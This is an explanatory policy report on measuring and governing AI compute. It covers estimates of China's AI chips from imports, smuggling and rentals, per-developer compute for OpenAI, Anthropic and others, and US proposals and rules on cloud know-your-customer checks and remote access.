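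By December 2026, Congress had two more ambitious proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. If the limits covered compute, CAISI would need regular figures from inside each company to enforce them, and those figures could be more detailed than any the 2023 order required.

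None of these proposals was close to becoming law. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

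Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. At its recent growth rate, the world's stock of AI compute would roughly quadruple in that time.

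## Estimating how much compute a country has

A government can require the companies it regulates to report their compute, but it has to estimate the compute of companies in a rival country. Most public estimates are of China's compute, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022 and wants to know how well the restrictions work.

### Adding up China's chips

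In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies could use by adding up four sources.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
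| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because the chip sellers publish accounts. Each time the US tightened its rules, Nvidia designed a chip that stayed within them. Chinese buyers got about 198,000 A100s before October 2022. Over the next year they bought the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but about the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. After the US restricted those too, Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s.

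The H20s make up most of the imported chips but less than half of the imported compute, because each has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. But they have unusually fast memory, and Zakaria considers them arguably better than H100s for inference. If each H20 counted as a full H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to 4.1 million.

Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese companies' own chips, and nine smaller companies supplied the rest. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, only 5% above Zakaria's total. The two figures may not be independent, because Zakaria used Epoch AI's data on Huawei, which combine several analysts' estimates.

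Many of these "domestic" chips also contain foreign parts. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC in violation of export controls, and would have made far fewer chips without them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026, which a forecast that only extended Huawei's past growth would not account for.

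The largest and least certain item is compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Zakaria estimated the size of known projects and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. One known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. Zakaria also asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, but none would say.

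Zakaria argues that Chinese developers probably can't use this compute for large training runs, because data take too long to travel between China and the foreign sites. A reader replied that this delay shouldn't prevent training, and that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, since chips in a training run mainly exchange data with other chips at the same site.

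The ends of the total's range are very close to the sum of the four low ends (1.75 million) and the sum of the four high ends (4.82 million). A range that wide would be appropriate only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. But the ranges for smuggled and rented chips are partly guesswork, and Zakaria is confident only that the total is correct to within an order of magnitude.

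The count also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is more compute than all the Huawei chips in Zakaria's count. Zakaria also left out pending orders with foreign companies. IFP reports that by January 2026 Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s, each counted as one H100 equivalent. Delivering them all would more than double the compute inside China, but Nvidia reportedly had only 700,000 in stock.

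### A second estimate from demand

A day after Zakaria's count, ChinaTalk published an estimate by Nick Corvino, who had worked out how much compute China's AI services need. The two didn't share their results until both had finished. Corvino's calculation has four steps:

- Inference: Chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other services keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
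- Spare inference capacity: About 55% of the chips deployed for inference are in use at any moment, so these services need about 431,000 H100e.
- Training: Developers use about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains models for four months a year at 80% utilization supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.
- Chips not in service: Inference and training together need about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.20 is about 2.8 million.

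Several of these inputs are rough. The training figure starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. Corvino raised this by half to allow for underreporting and then extrapolated to about 20 developers, plus other uses such as video models. The estimate for business use, the largest inference category, depends on the assumption that Chinese companies use 40% as much compute as American ones.

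The agreement between the two estimates proves little, because Corvino's answer depends heavily on the last step, the assumed share of China's chips that were working. A share of 10% would give a total of 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. Corvino chose 20% based on conversations and the range that others commonly propose, but 25% would have been equally defensible and would have given 2.2 million.

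The last step also seems to count some idle chips twice. The 558,000 H100e already includes spare inference capacity and training chips that are idle between runs. By Corvino's figures, only about 271,000 H100e are in use on average. If that is 20% of the total, China has about 1.4 million H100e.

The two estimates also measure slightly different things. Corvino's 20% applies to chips that China has bought, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's count is 1.8 million. The agreement between the estimates is some evidence that China's total is neither a few hundred thousand nor tens of millions, but it doesn't make 2.8 million much more likely than 1.5 million or 4 million.

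Estimates based on demand are especially poor at tracking growth. If Chinese inference grew fivefold in 2026, Corvino's method would put China's stock at about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. Adding Huawei's expected output and all two million H200s to Zakaria's total gives only 5.7 million. Companies would probably meet much of the extra demand by using their existing chips more fully, and the method would count that extra use as new hardware.

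### Estimating what smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates, one of the chips that left legitimate supply chains and one of the chips that dealers sold in China.

The first estimate starts with court cases and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centers reportedly contain tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported.

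Epoch AI then adjusts for allegations that may be false, shipments that may not have reached China, and smuggling that nobody has discovered. The last adjustment matters most. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of diverted chips, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It chose 25% partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100e.

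The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and gets a median of about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together.

Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. The average has a narrower range than either estimate, which makes sense if their errors are independent. But several cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

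Epoch AI's median is 47% higher than Zakaria's in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers chose. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation, a larger share than Zakaria assumed.

The Supermicro indictment raised Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, although the chips had moved months earlier. A government that tracked such estimates could conclude that smuggling had risen or fallen when only the number of prosecutions had changed.

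Even the indictment is unclear about how many servers reached China. It explicitly says that $510 million worth did, and suggests that most of the rest did too. Epoch AI assumes a total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

Counting only documented cases avoids many of these assumptions but almost certainly gives too low a figure. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked at six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in those documents and in trade data. It acknowledges that this method undercounts.

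### Trade records that don't match

Customs records can reveal smuggling that investigators haven't found. Juniewicz, for example, found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade. If that money went to servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would have bought the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

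Smuggling could produce this kind of gap because the exporter has more reason to lie than the importer. An exporter who breaks the rules has to disguise the shipment, but selling restricted American chips is legal in China, according to Epoch AI, so a Chinese importer has less to hide. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (October 2026) reported that the exporter had declared the servers as electrical components. If a Chinese importer declared such a shipment correctly, only China's records would list it as servers.

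Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China. One reason is that China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it goes next. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's records and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Many of these servers are also ordinary ones that are legal to sell to China.

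Nanos and colleagues use prices to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary servers. They estimate that the suspicious trade is worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. At the price implied by the Supermicro case, that would buy about 620,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

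Their company, SemiAnalysis, also says its private supply chain data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. If this refers to IT power, it equals 1.2 million H100e at the ratio for a site full of H100s, or 1.9 million at the ratio for Stargate Abilene. Adding $11 billion of chips to Epoch AI's median for 2025 gives about 1.3 million, so the figures are compatible. But SemiAnalysis sells the details to subscribers, which makes its estimate hard for others to check.

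### China's official figure

China publishes a total of its own. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. A petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations, so this is 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second. The reader's comment doesn't give the number format, and the answer depends on it:

- With 16-bit numbers: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 million H100s
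- With 8-bit numbers: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.8 million H100s

The 16-bit reading fits the other evidence better. Zakaria's count of legal imports and Chinese companies' own chips comes to about 1.4 million H100e, and smuggled chips bring it to 1.8 million. A total of 0.8 million would mean the official figure leaves out a large share of the chips China bought or made openly.

China's official figure might cover only chips that are installed and running, or only certain kinds of data center. It might also include older chips that Zakaria didn't count. To use the figure, a foreign government would need to know the number format and which facilities it covers. Even without those details, changes in the figure could show how fast China is adding compute, as long as officials kept the same definition every year.

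### How far China is behind in compute

Ratios of American to Chinese compute vary a lot, mainly because they compare different things.

| What the ratio compares | US to China |
|---|---|
| The rest of the world's compute and what Chinese companies can use, from ChinaTalk's total | 6 to 1 |
| Compute located in each country, from Epoch AI's customs estimates | 7 to 1 |
| National AI compute, from Parrack | 9 to 1 |
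| Top developers in each country, from the Institute for Progress | 10 to 1 |
| Compute owned by five US hyperscalers and by all Chinese companies, from Epoch AI | 14 to 1 |

The first ratio is calculated as if American companies could use all the compute that Chinese companies can't. The last ratio leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which together make up more than half of ChinaTalk's total. The 9-to-1 figure comes from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), which argues that this advantage in compute matters more than a lead of a few months in research.

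The Institute for Progress's figure, published in December 2026, is a projection of the gap between the top American and Chinese developers. Its similarity to Parrack's national ratio doesn't mean either is right. Two countries with equal compute could have leading developers with very different amounts of it if one country divided its chips among many more companies.

China seems to have many developers relative to its supply of chips. IFP estimates that two million H200s would provide about as much compute as one OpenAI-sized company has. All the chips in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, provided slightly less compute than that, and Corvino assumes that about 20 Chinese developers train models.

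Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. If China's government gave one developer most of the country's chips, that developer could have nearly as much compute as OpenAI, though spread over many sites. China's total compute would stay the same, so to notice the change, another government would need to know which Chinese companies were using which data centers.

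The compute gap between the US and China is likely to grow if China has to rely on its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e in 2026, about 25 times as much as Huawei. Chinese developers have stayed closer to the frontier than these ratios suggest, so the gap in compute may not produce an equally large gap in model capabilities.

### Location, ownership and control

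A country's total depends on whose compute analysts count. One approach is to count cloud regions, the places where a cloud company offers its services. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by University of Oxford researchers, maps the regions where customers can rent AI chips. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has since used a similar method.

Cloud companies publish lists of their regions and the chips they offer there, so a count of the regions with AI chips in each country is easy to repeat. But the count shows only whether a country has AI chips for rent, and a region with 1,000 chips can count the same as one with 100,000. It also misses private clusters, such as xAI's original Colossus. Counting regions is therefore a reasonable way to find countries with no public access to AI chips, but a poor way to compare the countries that have the most chips.

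In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth a total of $360 billion, and recorded each operator's nationality. American companies run 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the total value. Projects run by companies from the host country account for just 11%.

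The US government may have legal authority over much more compute than is on American soil. By one estimate, 54% of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the rest, the total potentially under US authority is 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%.

The 54% covers large data centers of all kinds, and the American share of AI compute is higher. Using Epoch AI's 72% instead gives 85%, or 81% if American companies run none of the data centers in China. Both results are rough, because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a proxy for compute and couldn't identify an operator for 36% of that investment. Their data also end in 2024, before much of the recent construction.

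Legal authority doesn't always give a government control, because the host country may object or the operator may resist. It doesn't always give the government information either. In August 2026, a US agency was still working out how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad, an issue that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

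A deal in Norway shows how the same chips can count toward several countries. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a Norwegian data center run by the British company Nscale. The data center's customer was Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance that provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The chips count toward Norway if compute is assigned by location, Britain if by operator, and China if by user. Because Nvidia designed them, they are also subject to American export rules. Nscale's filings for its US stock market listing didn't mention ByteDance directly, so an official who read them might have assigned the chips to Singapore.

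Totals based on users can also change much faster than totals based on location. In November 2026, the US began requiring licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that some sellers then refused to supply smaller cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese customers. If those companies drop their Chinese customers, the largest item in Zakaria's count could shrink within months without any chips moving.

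## Working out which developers use rented compute

Rented chips are as hard to assign to a developer as to a country. OpenAI and Anthropic, which barely appear in ownership data, rent chips from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the fullest public estimates of how much compute developers use. The estimates cover all the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) each used for research, training and inference.

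### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the easiest to estimate because it has disclosed its total power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusts the 2025 figure before converting it to chips:

- Rounding: OpenAI seems to round to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so the true figure could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower.
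- Meaning of "power": OpenAI doesn't say whether it means IT power or the power of whole facilities. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on IT power, partly because the other reading would give OpenAI surprisingly few chips. If OpenAI meant whole facilities, its IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
- Accuracy: OpenAI's own total could be wrong, and Epoch AI thinks it is slightly more likely to be too low than too high.

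These adjustments give a median of 1,950 megawatts of IT power. To convert that to compute, Epoch AI needs to know which chips OpenAI rents. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, after a lag of about one quarter.

The mix of chips matters because newer chips do more computation with the same power. Including its share of other IT equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports 690 of them. A GB200, from the Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), which gives 1,210 H100e per megawatt. If chips took longer to go from sale to use, OpenAI would have had fewer Blackwells at the end of 2025 and therefore less compute.

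The result is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the range spans about five months of growth.

Epoch AI made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of the year and divided that by the hourly price of renting a chip. This gave 1.64 million H100e, with a range of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The agreement with the power-based estimate is fairly good evidence for both, because the two methods start from different facts about the company. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch AI relies on the power figures because they apply to a specific date, while the spending figures cover a whole year.

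### Anthropic through a rival's memo

Anthropic has published no such power figures. Epoch AI relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, so Epoch AI considers anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts plausible.

Anthropic's chips are also more varied. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about 52% of Anthropic's power and provided 754 H100e per megawatt. The rest went to Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs, which average 977. The combined average is 865 H100e per megawatt, and multiplying that by a median of 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e. Uncertainty about the mix has little effect, since raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

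Spending data are harder to reconcile with this. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. If its compute were also 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, below Epoch AI's range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or used different accounting.

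Data center estimates support the higher figure. Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Another, in Mississippi, held about 200,000, and Anthropic was probably its main user. Together they would account for almost all of the 730,000, leaving very little for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rents in large numbers.

The growth rate of Anthropic's compute is less certain than the total. Epoch AI had no power figure for 2024, so it used spending to estimate that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of that year. The apparent 5.7-fold increase in 2025 therefore comes from comparing estimates made with two different methods. The spending method seems to underestimate Anthropic's compute for 2025. If it also does so for 2024, the true growth was slower.

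### Developers inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use compute whose owner is known, but their shares of it are not public. About 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Google's chief financial officer said that around half of its machine learning compute went to Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of Google Cloud's half, mainly to serve business customers, and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half. Under these assumptions, DeepMind accounted for 46% of the running compute, or about 1.6 million H100e.

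Both percentages are largely guesses. One piece of evidence is that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, which consist mostly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, so DeepMind probably had a comparable research budget. But Alphabet's figure also includes legal costs and philanthropy, and DeepMind pays less for each chip because Google designs its own.

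Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, divided between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Epoch AI estimates that the lab uses about half, but calls this figure "vibe-sy" because Meta publishes no breakdown. Epoch also adds about 90,000 H100e for compute that Meta may have rented.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Largest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
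| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Meaning of the disclosed power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Share of Google's compute |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Share of Meta's compute |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Smaller sites |

These estimates can't show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI. SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest range because the company mostly used two well-documented data centers that it owned.

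The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, so the five developers used about 38% of the total. A new competitor could therefore rent a lot of compute without anyone building a new data center.

The estimates are also old for such a fast-growing industry. Epoch AI released its figures for December 2025 in September 2026. If OpenAI's compute kept growing fourfold a year, it had almost tripled by then.

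### Models that run on a partner's chips

The totals depend partly on how analysts treat models that developers sell through other companies' clouds. A business can use Claude through Amazon, for example, or an OpenAI model through Microsoft. The developer earns money from this use but may not control the chips.

Epoch AI follows the companies' accounting. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts that compute, roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025, as Anthropic's. Microsoft paid for the compute that ran OpenAI's models in its cloud and passed on 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI probably leaves that compute out. It could have been as much as 25% the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

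The two companies' totals therefore don't measure quite the same thing. The better definition depends on what a government wants to know. A government estimating how large a model a developer could train next should leave out chips that the developer can't switch to research, but one estimating how many copies of a model could be running should include them. In April 2026, a new agreement ended OpenAI's share of revenue from its models that Microsoft hosts. An analyst who assigned compute according to revenue would then have had to stop counting the chips Microsoft uses to host those models as OpenAI's, even though the chips were still running them.

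### Clues in contracts and company filings

Large rental contracts often become public before the customer gets the chips. In 2025, Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. A government that read the announcement would have known that Meta would gain compute, but not when.

CoreWeave's next accounts don't name Meta, but they help show when Meta's compute arrived. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers provided 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta paid at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the contract's full rate, so most of the compute had probably not arrived.

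Similarly, Nvidia's annual report says that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting compute from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in the same words. This confirms that OpenAI was a large indirect customer, but it doesn't improve the estimate because the report doesn't give the amount.

Such clues identify the company that pays for the compute, which may not be the company that uses it. Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer, but Microsoft also rents compute to OpenAI, so OpenAI could have been using some of the chips behind Microsoft's 45%.

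SpaceX complicated attribution further in 2026 by renting compute to its competitors. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI's total for the end of 2025 to Anthropic's would cut SpaceXAI's total almost in half and raise Anthropic's by 25%. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, which in turn rents chips to Anthropic. Adding up what each company owns and rents would count some chips more than once, so Epoch AI leaves out whatever a parent company rents to others.

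The deal also shows why spending can be a misleading measure of compute. Anthropic will pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year. At the $1.95 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumed for Anthropic in 2024, $15 billion would rent about 880,000 H100e for a year, almost three times as many as Colossus 1 holds. The deal also includes part of Colossus 2, which explains some of the gap, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may also be paying far more than the usual price. Rental prices had risen about 30% by May 2026, so an analyst who used old prices would overestimate growth in compute.

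### What cloud providers already know

Cloud providers could answer many of these questions from their own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks keep records and check identities to help prevent money laundering. Providers would keep records of large customers, check what those customers tell regulators and, in some cases, cut off those that break the rules.

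Every provider has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could use these records to tell who a customer is, how much compute the customer has used and whether the customer is training a model or running one, without access to the customer's code or data. But the records would not show what data went into a model or whether the developer had tested it for a particular danger.

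A provider can use billing records to work out an upper limit on a customer's computation, even if it knows nothing about the work. At an H100's full rated speed on 8-bit numbers, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 14 million chip-hours, so a customer that rented fewer can't have completed a run of that size on those chips. At 40% utilization on 16-bit numbers, the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. A customer that rented an amount between the two figures might have completed it, but the provider would need utilization data to be sure.

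Any one provider's records may show only part of a customer's compute, even if the customer is honest. OpenAI, for example, rents from at least three large companies, so a government would have to combine their reports to count all the compute it rents. The government would also need reports from companies that supply their own AI labs, such as Google and Meta, and Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover these companies too.

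### Telling training from inference

A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Inference needs less coordination across the whole cluster, and demand for it tends to rise and fall during the day. A provider can observe these patterns without reading the customer's data.

Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably develop ways to classify this work, but they listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. They were judging feasibility, so a government shouldn't assume any particular error rate. Reinforcement learning has also made it harder to distinguish training from serving customers, because a model in this stage of training spends much of its time producing answers.

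A rough classification of the largest developers' jobs would still be valuable. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Monthly reports from providers could reveal such shifts even if they misclassified some jobs.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how a foreign developer could hide by renting through shell companies, disguising its location and spreading its work over several clusters. Resellers can also obscure who is using the compute, even if nobody intends to deceive, because the data center's records name the reseller and not its customers. Even when the customer is named, the name may reveal little, as with ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary in the Norwegian case.

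A single large training run is harder to divide among providers than experiments or inference. Records from cloud providers are therefore more likely to reveal a very large run than the many smaller jobs that make up most of a developer's research.

### Chinese companies that rent American chips

Rentals by Chinese developers are a good test of how much governments know, because the United States has a strong interest in them. Tan collects several reported cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s, equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where customers often reserve compute for five to seven years.

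INF Tech's 2,300 chips are equivalent to about 5,800 H100s, which could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 in about three weeks. V3 is no longer a frontier model, but it was among the strongest open models when DeepSeek released it in late 2024. Tan reports an argument that INF Tech's chips were too few to matter because training a new frontier model would take orders of magnitude more, but that seems too strong.

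*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The low figure adds up reported deals. For the high figure, King starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million, and subtracting compute set aside for US frontier developers leaves 11 million. After further adjustments, King concludes that about 9 million were available to rent.

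The high figure is the size of the market, and nothing suggests that Chinese companies rent all of it. King thinks the true amount is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate, and ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1 million. Both estimates depend on journalists and analysts finding the deals. King knows of no cloud provider that shares its total for Chinese customers with the US government, so officials may know little more than the public.

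### Rules that would identify customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed collecting this information through a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which would have required cloud providers to identify their customers and keep records of their identities. The rule would have covered American cloud providers and their foreign resellers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

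Providers would have had to identify foreign customers and report any deal that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology*, the reporting duty would have applied if a provider knew about the training or was aware that it was highly probable. A provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately ignoring the signs.

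Trump's regulatory freeze stopped the proposal in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes it as not enacted, based on a copy from that March. The identification requirement still had a legal basis, because it came from an order that Trump signed in January 2021, but the reports on AI training came from the Biden order that Trump later revoked. The proposal applied only to foreign customers, so officials would have learned nothing from it about OpenAI or Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recommended extending it to large domestic customers for this reason.

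Export controls did not fill the gap, because the Commerce Department had long held that renting out computing power is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 official opinion, which the department reaffirmed in 2014.

The department narrowed that exemption in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows the data center will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data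 centers serving such companies must identify their end users. License applications could therefore give officials the first systematic record of compute rentals by Chinese companies, though only of rentals that data centers recognize as Chinese and declare.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that export officials use to compare chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A cluster that size could supply V3's chip-hours in about five months. The rule combines the performance of data centers that share work over a network, which makes it harder to split a large run. But a company could still rent from several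 unconnected data centers, each below the threshold, and run smaller jobs in each one.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users. Applying this exemption requires determining what a customer's chips are doing. That may be difficult, because Meta's recommenders are large models with the same basic design as language models. ByteDance has a legitimate use for recommenders in TikTok but also develops frontier models, so identifying it as the customer would not settle whether it needs a license.

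Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to get a license or risk losing access to future chips. Their applications should arrive by mid-February 2027, so officials could learn about deals that King had to estimate from press reports.

Stricter rules could also reduce what the United States knows. Tan points out that US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. A Chinese developer that rents from an American company may be easier to observe than one that uses Huawei chips at home. Tan suspects that Chinese companies already prefer data centers outside the United States because of this, and considers it an open question whether the intelligence is worth the security risk of letting them rent.

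The November rule probably does little about chips inside the United States, because selling them to an American company there isn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by extending export controls to remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security would still have to write rules requiring providers to check their customers before the Act could help identify anyone.

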